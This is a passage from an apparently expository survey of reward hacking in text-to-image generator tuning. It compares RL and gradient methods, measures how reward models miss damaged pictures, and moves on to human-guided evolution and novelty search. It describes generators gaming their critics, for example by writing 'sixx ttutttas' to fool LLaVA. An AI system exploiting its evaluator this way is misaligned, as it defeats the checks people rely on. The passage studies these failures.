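Here *A* is the advantage, *x*ₜ is the picture with *t* steps to go, *p* is the probability of a step, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. All 50 steps share the same *A*, because the reward model scores only the finished picture. If a picture of a turtle with five legs scores well for its colours, the update also reinforces the steps that produced the extra leg.

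Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise completely determines the picture, leaving no random steps to make more or less probable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, added randomness to every step in a way that keeps the overall distribution of pictures the same. Their method generates a group of pictures for one prompt and compares them only with each other:

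*A* = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Four pictures that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and four that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get exactly the same advantages. So once all of a generator's pictures are good, small differences in score affect training as strongly as large ones did before, even if the small differences are mostly the critic's errors.

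Both methods are designed to keep each update small. They compare a step's probability under the new and old weights, and ignore any further gain once the ratio of new to old probability passes a limit such as 1.0001. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that this limit fails for high-scoring pictures. The recorded step came from a bell curve centred on the old prediction, so moving the centre in any direction tends to make that step less probable, and the ratio usually stays below 1. In the Flow-GRPO run they examined, the upper limit never took effect, so training could keep moving the generator towards high-scoring pictures.

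After Wang and colleagues corrected the ratio and evened out the updates across steps, a generator tuned on text recognition scored 0.93, compared with 0.94 before. Its average on three other reward models fell by 1% instead of 12%. Some of the damage from reward tuning therefore comes from how the generator is updated, and two generators with nearly the same score can differ considerably in quality.

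### Passing the critic's gradient back

If software can compute the reward model's gradient, training needs less trial and error. The toy critic from the first section scored two pixels, *a* and *b*, as 2*a* − *b*. Suppose raising one of the generator's weights by 1 raises *a* by 3 and *b* by 1. The score then rises by 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, so training increases that weight. Backpropagation does this calculation for every weight in a real generator.

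*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, which generates a picture in 50 steps, scores it and passes the gradient back through the steps. Passing the gradient back through all 50 worked poorly because the gradients grew out of control, and using only the last step gave the best trade-off. On an aesthetic predictor, the most efficient version of DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. An earlier method, ReFL, stops at a random point near the end of the process, predicts the finished picture in one jump and passes the gradient back from there.

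This route needs a critic with a usable gradient. Clark and colleagues had to rewrite the JPEG algorithm to get one. DDPO and Flow-GRPO can also use a critic without a gradient, such as a count of objects or misspelt letters.

Gradient methods may be more prone to reward hacking, since they follow the critic's responses pixel by pixel. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare the problem to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image cause a large change in a classifier's output. They measured how far a reward model's score drops when each picture changes slightly in the worst direction:

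sharpness = average of [ *r*(*x*) − lowest *r* within a small distance of *x* ]

In one experiment, researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a preference model and tracked that model's sharpness with respect to the generated pictures. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with the pictures' scores on a second preference model and −0.67 with their scores on a third. This fits the comparison with adversarial attacks, but sharpness and the scores could both drift as training goes on, so the correlation doesn't show that sharpness caused the scores to fall. Reward hacking also happens with DDPO and Flow-GRPO, which don't use the reward model's gradient.

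### The critics in use

The table lists six reward models that recur in these experiments. *ImageReward* (2023) introduced ReFL and the ImageReward model, which it describes as the first general-purpose model of human preferences for text-to-image generation.

| Reward model | What it is | What its scores reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | A small model that reads CLIP's description of the image | Human ratings from 1 to 10, without regard to the prompt |
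| HPS (Human Preference Score) | A CLIP model with further training | Which of two generated images people preferred for a prompt |
| PickScore | A CLIP model with further training | Choices by users of a web app who generated and compared images |
| ImageReward | A vision-language model with further training | 137,000 expert comparisons |
| Grounding DINO | An object detector | Whether the objects in the prompt are present |
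| ORM | A fine-tuned vision-language model | Whether the image matches the prompt |

Three of the six build on CLIP, so they may share some of its errors.

Rule-based rewards are simpler still. For text, Liu and colleagues used

score = max(1 − edits / letters, 0)

where "edits" is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the lettering, and "letters" is the length of the requested text. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The rest of the picture doesn't enter the formula.

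### One generator, one reward at a time

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned the same generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards to compare their effects. Janus-Pro produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, instead of removing noise. They tuned it on HPS, Grounding DINO and ORM in separate runs of about 3,000 steps, one for each reward. In each run, they also tracked scores from reward models that were not used for tuning.

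Tuning on HPS made the colours vivid and then oversaturated. HPS and the aesthetic score rose, while the scores for placing the right objects in the right arrangement fell. Hong and colleagues plotted only the first 1,200 steps of this run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. The runs on Grounding DINO and ORM produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Each run's target score rose steadily, but HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of technical quality, fell. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO helped only partly.

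All the runs produced structural damage, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. None of the rewards reliably discouraged it.

The benchmark results are less discouraging. GPT-4o rated images from tuned Janus-Pro generators with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for realism and consistency with the prompt.

| Reward used for tuning | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 7B | Consistency, 7B |
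|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.242 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.296 | 0.475 | 0.416 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.291 | 0.517 | 0.445 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.321 | 0.580 | 0.442 |

Every reward improved the small generator on both measures. The large generator became less realistic when tuned on HPS or Grounding DINO, and HPS also made it less consistent with the prompt. Only the large generator tuned on HPS scored lower than before tuning on the benchmark's overall score, which includes aesthetics. If GPT-4o's judgement is treated as a measure of true quality, that is the only one of these six runs that meets Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion for reward hacking.

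Before tuning, the small generator may have been weak enough that even a crude critic could help. Krol and McCormack's critics could similarly tell messy drawings from structured ones but could not pick out the best. The average can also improve while some individual pictures are damaged, and Hong and colleagues tested separately whether reward models could detect that damage.

### Damage the critic does not register

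The test used 202 pairs of images, each with one undamaged and one visibly damaged picture for the same prompt. A reward model got one point when it scored the undamaged picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50.

| Reward model | Undamaged picture higher | Tie | Damaged picture higher | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
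| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

UnifiedReward is a vision-language model fine-tuned to score images. A critic that never ties and picks by coin flip would score the undamaged picture higher at a rate between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of such tests. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range. The aesthetic predictor falls just below it, so it tended to score the damaged picture higher. A critic that Hong and colleagues built to spot damage reached 0.80.

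Grounding DINO's middling rate comes from a different problem, which is that the detector usually misses damage. It gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. In the 59 pairs where the scores differed, it scored the undamaged picture higher 46 times, so it seldom rewards damage.

That difference matters during training because if four pictures in a group get the same score, their advantages are all zero and the generator learns nothing from them. A duplicated limb that leaves the score unchanged is therefore a by-product that the critic failed to penalise, not an exploit in the strict sense of a feature that raises the score. With the aesthetic predictor, selection might favour damage. But the two pictures in a pair can also differ in other ways, and if the damaged ones happened to be more colourful, the predictor may have responded to the colour.

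Wang and colleagues found other kinds of damage. A version of the generator Flux tuned with a related method, DanceGRPO, produced pictures with horizontal and vertical stripes. Badly over-tuned generators also lost some of their ability to clean up fine detail, which left noise in the finished picture.

The older bell-curve critic of Ross and colleagues had a similar weakness, because it scored small versions of images that lacked most of the detail in the large ones. This is only a resemblance, since the 202 pairs measure how badly reward models detect damage but don't show whether image size contributes to the problem.

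The pairs are also relevant to checking for reward hacking, because researchers often use other reward models as judges. Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without a KL penalty on three rewards: text recognition, PickScore and GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colours and positions of objects. Four other models then judged the results, and the last row gives each judge's rate on the 202 pairs.

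| | Aesthetic predictor | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Tuned on text recognition | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Tuned on PickScore | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
| Rate on damaged pairs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

All four judges' scores dropped under GenEval and text recognition, which is clear evidence of harm. DeQA's score fell most sharply under GenEval, so it evidently detects some kinds of poor quality even though it was at chance on structural damage. The gains under PickScore are weaker evidence of improvement, because Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with the judges. They report very little reward hacking on any of the three tasks when training includes a KL penalty, but that conclusion relies partly on the same judges.

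### The critic's taste becomes the generator's style

Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately on the aesthetic predictor, HPS and PickScore, using the same 45 animal prompts. Starting from identical noise, the tuned generators produced different pictures. Tuning on HPS generally led to more colourful, less photographic ones. Black and colleagues had already found that tuning on the aesthetic predictor turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the predictor's training data were mostly artworks.

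Den Heijer and Eiben's formulas also produced different styles in one evolutionary system. In both cases, researchers changed only the critic, so this parallel has been tested, although they judged the styles by eye.

Both teams also checked whether pictures made for one critic score well on another. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion averaged 0.270 on HPS. Tuning on HPS raised this to 0.354, while tuning on PickScore raised it to only 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. The gap is surprisingly wide, because HPS and PickScore both started from the same CLIP model and were trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Much of what raises one score seems specific to that critic.

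A generator that Clark and colleagues tuned only on animals also drew other subjects in the learned style. After larger runs on preference models, some prompts for a simple drawing produced elaborate pictures. Because these pictures didn't follow the prompt, they are easier to call reward hacking than a general shift towards painting, which some users would welcome.

It isn't always clear whether the critic causes a change in style. Black and colleagues tuned a generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and a second program compared the description with the prompt. After tuning, the pictures matched their prompts better, but nearly all looked more like cartoons. This may be because LLaVA recognises the content of simple cartoons more easily. The generator may also have learned from its original training data that pictures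 of animals on bicycles are usually cartoons, in which case matching the prompt better would itself make the pictures more cartoonish.

### More of whatever scores

For the prompt "a bowl of fruit", Clark and colleagues used an object detector to reward strawberries. The reward was the sum of the detector's scores for every strawberry it found, and the bowls contained more strawberries as training went on. Five strawberries scored at 0.8 each would give a reward of 4, while ten less convincing ones at 0.5 would give 5.

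Repetition also often raised AlexNet's confidence in fooling images. AlexNet had learned this response, whereas the researchers wrote the strawberry reward themselves.

A different formula can remove this exploit. In Liu and colleagues' counting task, the reward was

1 − |objects found − objects requested| / objects requested

If a prompt asks for four giraffes, an image with four scores 1, one with five scores 0.75, and one with eight scores 0. The generator's accuracy on counting prompts rose from 50% to 95%.

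Wang and colleagues saw lettering take up more and more of the image during text-recognition training, until the generator produced correct text and little else. The score doesn't increase with the size of the lettering, so this isn't simply the strawberry problem again. Large text may be easier for the software to read, though they didn't test that.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) list repetitive structures and exaggerated local patterns among the usual signs of reward hacking. They blame the practice of giving every denoising step the same final score. Early steps settle the broad layout and late ones only the details, so optimizing for the score in late steps can exaggerate details without improving the picture. This may explain some of the repetition, but it can't fully explain reward hacking, because DRaFT's most efficient version passes the gradient through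 only the last step and still ended up producing nearly identical pictures.

### Only what the detector needs

Wang and colleagues found simplified scenes like those in Hong and colleagues' Grounding DINO run. They looked at what an over-tuned generator predicted partway through making a picture. Even in the early steps, when the original model's predictions were still a rough sketch of a whole scene, the tuned model's predictions already showed a plain layout with the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and left out most of the surroundings.

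A detector gives no reward for a background and could mistake part of it for another object, so leaving the background out is safe. A text-recognition reward likewise gives no credit for anything except the lettering. When Wang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on that reward, its text score rose from 0.58 to 0.94, but its GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 because it had become worse at drawing the right objects in the right places.

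These simplified scenes resemble the images evolved for face detectors, which contained little beyond the contrasts the detector measured. But the tuned generators did much better, because they drew the dog and the table, while most of the evolved images didn't resemble their target.

Liu and colleagues also found that their generator improved on prompts unlike those in its training. After they trained it to draw two, three or four objects, its accuracy on prompts for five or six rose from 13% to 48%. Its overall accuracy on prompts with kinds of object not used in training rose from 64% to 90%. A detector reward can therefore teach a generator to follow prompts while making its pictures worse in other ways.

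The same question is likely to arise with video. Liu and colleagues suggest using object detectors and trackers as simple rewards for physical realism and consistency between frames, but say that more advanced reward models are needed. A reward based on tracking a ball across the screen would not penalize an empty background.

### Writing the answer in the picture

Black and colleagues also tried to train a generator to draw the right number of animals, using prompts that specified the number and LLaVA's descriptions of the images as the critic. The generator began writing the number in the picture. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The lettering was close enough to "six turtles" that LLaVA relied on the text instead of the animals.

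Researchers call this a typographic attack. CLIP has the same weakness, and Fort and Whitaker tried to keep their search from exploiting it. In both cases, the critic responds to written words as if they were the things they name. Neither team measured how often this happened or how much the lettering added to the score. They could find out by painting over the words and scoring the pictures again.

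The turtle example also shows why this exploit can be hard to block with a better description of the task. The prompt asked for a number of animals, and a picture with that number written on it would be reasonable on a child's counting poster. The image failed because the count was wrong, and the critic had no separate way to check the count.

### The same picture every time

When Clark and colleagues tuned a generator on the aesthetic predictor, its pictures improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. When Liu and colleagues used PickScore without the KL penalty, their generator also settled on one style and produced almost the same picture from different starting noise. Wang and colleagues found that a generator tuned on PickScore kept drawing the same face and distorted people's bodies, even though its average score on three other reward models had risen by 16%.

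Those judges missed the problem because they score pictures one at a time. A single portrait may look fine, and the repetition appears only when someone puts several side by side.

*Towards Better Alignment* (2025) measured the loss of variety with the Inception Score, which has a minimum of 1 and is higher when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently and they fall into many different classes. Tuning Stable Diffusion with DDPO, using CLIP's measure of how well a picture matches its prompt as the reward, lowered the score on all three sets of prompts: from 1.32 to 1.29, from 1.41 to 1.33 and from 1.36 to 1.33. These drops are modest, and the scores were already low before tuning.

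Researchers disagree about the cause. Clark and colleagues count this collapse as reward hacking, which they say points to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that the collapse follows from maximising the average reward, whatever the reward is. Suppose two excellent pictures fit a prompt, one scoring 8.0 and the other 7.9. A generator that alternates between them averages 7.95, and one that always draws the first averages 8.0. Training therefore favours the less varied generator, even if the scores are accurate.

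The argument is convincing for rewards that score each picture separately, and it explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They randomly switched off as much as 95% of the aesthetic predictor's connections during training, but the pictures still collapsed because this only replaces one reward with another to maximise. They also added a reward for differences between pictures, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures overly stylised.

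Whether the collapse counts as reward hacking depends on what people want. If quality means the average quality of individual pictures, a generator that repeats one excellent picture isn't reward hacking. But most users would object to the repetition, which suggests that quality should include variety, and a score for single pictures can't measure that.

A tuned generator that keeps producing the same face resembles an evolving population taken over by one design, an older problem that appears in Martin and colleagues' simulations of biomorphs. But an artist can restart evolution to get a different picture, whereas the generator keeps its new weights.

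### Why the exploits look more competent

A search over raw pixels or formulas starts with meaningless images and may reach a high score without producing a recognisable picture. A pretrained generator already produces recognisable pictures and changes gradually during tuning, so tuning usually produces exploits that still look like pictures before ones that look like static.

An experiment by Clark and colleagues comes close to testing this. They tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a bear, a dog or a mouse that ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, would label as a cat. The reward was the classifier's confidence in the wrong class, much like the fitness that Nguyen and colleagues used with AlexNet. Whereas evolution had produced abstract patterns and static, the tuned generator drew animals that mostly kept their original shapes but had cat-like textures.

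Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier relies heavily on texture, which fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that AlexNet responded more to local details than to overall structure. The exploits are similar, but the images made with the generator look far more natural. The two studies also used different classifiers and search methods, so the comparison isn't clean.

A pretrained generator can still produce static. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures with large file sizes after JPEG compression. It first added sharp edges and fine noise around its animals, and with enough training it produced noise with no recognisable content. When Clark and colleagues used a similar reward, their generator drew an octopus with more than eight arms, then stopped producing a recognisable octopus at all.

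This result most closely matches the older experiments. In Ekárt and colleagues' program, random noise was also the best-scoring basic pattern on the compression formula. Both critics directly rewarded images that are hard to compress, and noise is the hardest kind. When Black and colleagues reversed the reward to favour small files, their generator removed the background and smoothed what remained, but the animals were still recognisable.

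## Human selection in place of an automated critic

A person would catch many of the exploits described so far. Someone breeding a picture of a starfish wouldn't accept an orange and blue pattern without arms, and someone who asked for six turtles would notice that the image shows eight. But people are slow, they tire quickly, and their tastes shift. The website Picbreeder shows what human selection can do with the same encoding that produced fooling images.

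### Breeding pictures with strangers

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a site that showed each user 15 CPPN images at a time. The user picked 1 to 14 of them, and the program mated and mutated those to make the next 15. This continued until the user published an image.

Any other user could then branch the published image, which means starting a new session from a copy of it. The original stayed on the site, so two people who wanted to change an image in different ways could both do so. One user needed 40 generations to evolve a landscape from a random start. A second landscape, branched from the first, reused its shoreline and skyline and took only 14 generations.

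The site opened in August 2007. Three years later, users had made more than 155,000 selections and published more than 7,500 images, 88% of which began as branches. An average session lasted 20 generations, but the average image took 151 generations, counting those of its ancestors. At 15 images per generation, that is about 2,300 images, spread over roughly 11 sessions. Users evolved faces, animals, landscapes and planets, although Secretan and colleagues concede that the site could not compete with expert artists.

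They also point out that only 15 of the 763 top-rated images took 20 generations or fewer, the usual limit for one person. This is weaker evidence that longer evolution helps than it seems, because half of all published images took at least 135 generations. Branching let evolution run longer, but among rated images, the correlation between the number of generations and the average rating was only 0.09.

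Picbreeder's results depended heavily on a few dedicated people. Most visitors only looked at images. One user published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the total, and the ten most active users published over half of the top-rated ones.

### Same encoding, different selector

CPPNs produce symmetry and repetition by themselves, but Picbreeder's images became recognisable because of the users' choices. Secretan and colleagues checked this by evolving CPPNs with randomly chosen parents, for about as many generations as the images on the site had taken. The results had more structure than static but didn't resemble anything familiar.

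Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of encoding but let AlexNet do the selecting.

| | Picbreeder | AlexNet as critic |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | Hundreds of users | One network |
| Target | Whatever the user liked | 1,000 ImageNet classes |
| Generations | 151 on average, over many sessions | 5,000 in one run |
| Images kept | Those that users chose to publish | The highest-scoring image for each class |
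| Outcome | Many recognisable images | High confidence, mostly unrecognisable images |

AlexNet often recognised Picbreeder images too, so the encoding could produce images that both people and the network recognised. But maximising AlexNet's score led the search away from such images.

Much more than the selector differed between Picbreeder and the AlexNet runs, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Picbreeder's users could build on each other's work and name an image after seeing what it had become, so someone who set out to breed a butterfly could publish a face. The AlexNet runs allowed a little of this flexibility, since MAP-Elites checked every new image against the current best in all the classes, and an image descended from a lizard could become the best dog. But those runs had to produce a winner for every class, including those that CPPNs draw badly, while Picbreeder's users could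 abandon their failures without publishing them. The encodings also differed slightly. Picbreeder's CPPNs received each pixel's distance from the centre as well as its coordinates, which probably made round shapes easier to produce.

Earle and colleagues removed some of these differences by using vision-language models in place of Picbreeder's human users. Several models drifted into noise despite the branching, so branching doesn't guarantee recognisable images when the selector is poor. Gemini 2.5 Pro did find recognisable images, so the selector doesn't have to be human.

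### How much one person can judge

McCormack and Lomas give 16 to 25 images as the typical population size in interactive evolution. With 20 images per generation and 20 generations, which Takagi gives as the usual maximum, a person sees 400 images in a session. Freiberger and colleagues' evolved CLIPMasterPrint required about 558,000 images. At one image per second, a person would need 155 hours to view them.

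Human selection is slow, which keeps the search small. A small search is less likely to find excellent images, but it also has fewer chances to find weak spots in the person's judgement. Picbreeder shows that human selection can hold up over a few thousand images, far longer than LeNet did, but not what would happen over half a million.

Some programs limit the number of candidates on screen more than they need to. Dorin (2013), in *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art*, notes that many treat more than 16 as too taxing. His own artwork *Meniscus* breeds simple animated creatures, and he found it easy to scan hundreds of miniatures because he could quickly dismiss any that were static, tiny or too familiar. Scanning hundreds may not work for detailed pictures that people have to study one at a time.

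People's scores also drift during a session. This was a problem for programs trained to predict a user's taste, but it matters less when the user scores the images as they evolve. In simulations that Takagi describes, fluctuations measured in real people's judgements had little effect on the search.

Takagi's review covers several ways to get more out of a tired user:

- Rating images on five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced fatigue. In simulations, the coarser scores slowed evolution noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, by which time most people would have stopped.
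- In a program for composing faces, users could lock a feature they liked, such as the eyes, so that evolution left it alone. Each step took 30% longer, but the search finished sooner and got closer to the target face.
- Another program drew a two-dimensional map of the candidates and their scores, and the user pointed to a promising area. On standard mathematical test problems, a population of 20 then did as well as an ordinary search with 100 to 1,000.

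In the last two methods, the person directs the search as well as judging each image, whereas an automated critic only scores the images.

### Pooling many people's choices

Sharing the work among many people reduces each person's fatigue, but someone has to decide how to combine their choices. Karl Sims's installation *Galápagos*, shown in Tokyo from 1997 to 2000, let visitors breed animated 3D creatures on 12 screens. Sims (1997), in *Galápagos*, explains that visitors chose creatures by standing on sensors, as they had in his earlier *Genetic Images*. The instructions in the DeCordova Museum's *Decordova Exhibit* (1999) describe the same method. Galanter (2009), in *Truth to Process*, instead writes that fitness was the time people spent looking at an image.

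The difference matters because stepping on a sensor is a deliberate choice, while viewing time is a proxy for preference. People may look longer at a creature because it is confusing or ugly, and a search that rewarded viewing time could breed more like it.

In *Galápagos*, chosen creatures stayed on their screens and offspring appeared only on the others, so having more people choose at once could slow the search. One choice left 11 screens for new creatures, while six choices left six. The DeCordova Museum therefore advised that no more than three people choose at once.

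The screen saver Electric Sheep collected votes over the internet. According to the ISEA Archives' *Artist Statement*, users' computers rendered animations called sheep, each specified by a genetic code, and votes influenced which sheep survived and mated. Users could also add hand-designed sheep to the population. In *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver*, Draves (2005) analysed 11 weeks of data and concluded that the system worked more as an amplifier of its users' creativity than as an optimiser. Voting alone therefore can't account for its good images.

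Evolution by voting can also be very slow. The Living Image Project, another online system that evolved CPPNs, replaced a generation only after 300 votes. Secretan and colleagues report that it collected 8,346 votes in 14 months and completed only 25 generations. Users had no way to coordinate, so some could vote for an emerging face while others voted against it.

Galanter raises a different objection, that taste derived from polling leads to mediocre results. He cites Komar and Melamid, two artists who satirised the idea by making paintings to match opinion polls. Averaging scores can favour a mediocre image. Suppose five people give one image scores of 10, 10, 2, 2 and 2, and all give another image a 6. The second wins by an average of 6 to 5.2, although two people loved the first. On Picbreeder, those two people could have continued evolving the first image on their own.

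### Five raters and an automatic score

Hall and Yaman's experiment compares people with a program more closely than Picbreeder does, because the NIMA run and the human-guided run started from the same 15 images and used the same algorithm. In the human-guided run, five raters each scored every image from 1 to 10, for a total of 375 ratings, and an image's fitness was its average score. Viewers chose the human-guided images over random ones 60% of the time, and only those images did better than chance.

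The human-guided run still made some use of the automatic critic. Half the time, the algorithm mutated an image using the 100-step adjustment for NIMA that Hall and Yaman also tested separately, so the raters were choosing partly among images already adjusted for NIMA. But the adjustments alone made no overall difference to viewers, so the raters' choices probably account for most of the gain.

Hall and Yaman's significance test makes the 60% result look more certain than it is, because it treats the 310 choices, 185 of which favoured the evolved image, as independent. The choices came from 31 people judging the same ten pairs, and all ten evolved images came from a single run. Viewers favoured the evolved image in eight of the ten pairs, and ten coin flips would produce eight or more heads about 5% of the time.

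The experiment also provides some evidence that polling can improve on chance. The five raters often disagreed, and one image received scores ranging from 1 to 10. Averaging their ratings still produced images that outsiders tended to prefer to random ones, though images can meet that standard and still be mediocre. Hall and Yaman also found these images more varied than those from the NIMA run.

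The raters seem to have responded partly to novelty. When two images became too similar, the algorithm replaced one with a new random image that had also been through NIMA's adjustments. It did this 17 times. Fourteen of the new images scored above their generation's average, and all 17 together averaged 0.67 points above it. If selection had been improving the whole population, these unselected images should usually have scored below average. Hall and Yaman suggest that people liked seeing something new. The 60% figure is compatible with this result because it comes from the best images of the run, not typical ones.

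### Sharing the work with a program

In several systems, a program does most of the scoring and a person can correct it. In one mode of Machado and Cardoso's NEvAr, the user's scores override the formula's. A user who notices that the formula gives dull images high scores can lower those scores without scoring everything else.

Another approach has the program choose what the person sees. Takagi describes systems that predict the user's scores for 200 candidates and display only the ten with the highest predictions. This effectively lets the person search a population 20 times as large, but the program's mistakes also affect which images they see. If the program greatly overrates one candidate in 20, a set of 200 would contain ten of these on average, enough to fill the screen with poor images. The person could reject all ten and so give the program better examples to learn from, but couldn't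 choose a good image that the program had left out.

Better predictions also don't necessarily make the task easier. One program arranged images by predicted score. Its predictions worked well in simulation, but tests with people didn't show a significant reduction in fatigue.

A person can also make selections only occasionally. A system for detecting damage in stainless steel, also described in Takagi's review, evolved automatically and used human selection every 100th generation. Such long gaps could be risky for images, since CPPN evolution needed only a few generations to fool LeNet. Exploits might take over the whole population before the person returned, leaving nothing good to choose.

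A computed score can also supplement a person's choices. Kowaliw's EvoEco adds a measure of creativity to the user's selections, and people rated it more creative than the versions it was compared with. The user still sees the images and can reject any that the measure overrates.

### Live choices and stored preferences

Reward models such as HPS, PickScore and ImageReward are also trained on human choices, but people made those choices before tuning began. The search can produce images unlike the ones people judged, and the reward model then has to extrapolate. In live selection, a person judges the images the search is producing.

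Andy Lomas used his ratings of evolved forms to guide further evolution and, later, to train a network. Over several weeks, he generated small populations of forms, rated them and used the ratings to guide the next population, so he could respond to anything new that appeared. When McCormack and Lomas trained the network on the collection, his ratings were fixed, and the network had to predict how he would rate anything different.

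A scorer trained on past human judgments gives people no chance to object to new pictures. Hong and colleagues' damaged pictures had visible faults, such as duplicated limbs, but HPS preferred the undamaged picture barely more often than chance. A person watching the tuning could probably have marked such pictures down as soon as they appeared.

Collecting live ratings would take a lot of human work, but it may be feasible. Black and colleagues' method generates 256 pictures per round, so a hundred rounds would require 25,600 ratings, or about 36 hours of work at five seconds each. A team could share that work, but would have to repeat it for every new tuning run. A reward model's training data only has to be collected once, however many runs use the model.

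If a rater's standards drifted, it would matter less than in older attempts to learn a user's taste, because Flow-GRPO compares pictures only with others in the same group. A rater who became two points harsher between rounds would change ratings of 4, 5, 7 and 8 to 2, 3, 5 and 6, which produce the same advantages and so have the same effect on training.

However, live ratings can't correct a bias that the raters share. Hall and Yaman looked at images that NIMA's adjustments had changed, and their impression was that viewers liked sharper contours and more intense colours, and cared less for changes in colour or composition. That impression comes from 20 pairs of images, but it suggests that a search could please people with superficial changes too.

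It also complicates the explanation for the oversaturated colours in Hong and colleagues' HPS run. HPS may have wrongly given more colourful pictures higher scores however saturated they already were, in which case live raters would have objected when the pictures became garish. But if people tend to pick the more colourful of two pictures shown side by side, live selection could also raise the saturation a little at a time. Whether that counts as reward hacking depends on whether these quick choices define the quality people want or are only another proxy for it.

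## Searching for novelty and variety

Picbreeder's users sometimes had their own goals, but the site as a whole had no target. Some researchers thought this was why it worked so well. They designed algorithms that reward results for differing from earlier ones, or that keep the best results of many kinds instead of a single winner. These algorithms can stop a search from settling on a single design, but the image experiments give little reason to think they also protect it from the critic's mistakes.

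### Trying to evolve the same images again

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images that Picbreeder had already produced and tried to evolve them on purpose. They used the same CPPNs and mutation code, but a program replaced the user and scored each candidate by how closely it matched the target. For each pixel's brightness, and each difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, the program computed

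error = 1 − *e*^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

where *c* is the candidate's value and *t* is the target's. Fitness was 1 minus the square of the average error, and a fitness above 0.75 counted as a success. A candidate with every value off by 0.1 would pass with 0.85, and one with every value off by 0.2 would fail with 0.60.

Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 images per generation.

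| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Picbreeder's users reached the skull after 74 generations of 15 images each, or about 1,100 in total. None of the 20 automated runs found it, although each could score up to 4.5 million images. Even the runs that succeeded with other target images produced bloated networks. The re-evolved crescents had 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original.

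The scoring formula did work on an easier task. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and evolution only had to adjust five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They blame the failures on harder tasks on the images that lead to the target, which they call stepping stones. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a donut and a dish, so a program looking for a skull would have rejected them. A more accurate way of comparing images would have scored them even lower. Evolution instead improved the match one patch at a time, adding more network for each.

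The comparison favors Picbreeder because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after users had found them. Those users never had to produce that particular skull, only something they wanted to publish. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch. They also didn't test whether a search that ignores the six targets could reach them, so the experiment shows that aiming at a complex image fails, but not that another method would succeed.

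This failure is also quite different from reward hacking. A wrong picture is unlikely to score well when the score measures pixel-by-pixel similarity to one target, but that score gave the search almost no gradual improvements to follow. AlexNet's confidence was easy to raise gradually, but thousands of wrong pictures scored highly on it.

### How novelty search works

The more ambitious a goal is, the less its score tells the search about which way to go, according to Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. Their algorithm, novelty search, drops the goal altogether. It describes each candidate with a set of numbers, called a behaviour description because the early experiments used simulated robots. It then compares that description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier finds. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty with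 an ordinary goal, gives the usual formula:

novelty of *x* = (1/*k*) × Σ distance(*x*, *μ*ᵢ)

Here *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are the *k* nearest neighbours of *x*. The most novel candidates become parents, and those above some threshold join the archive.

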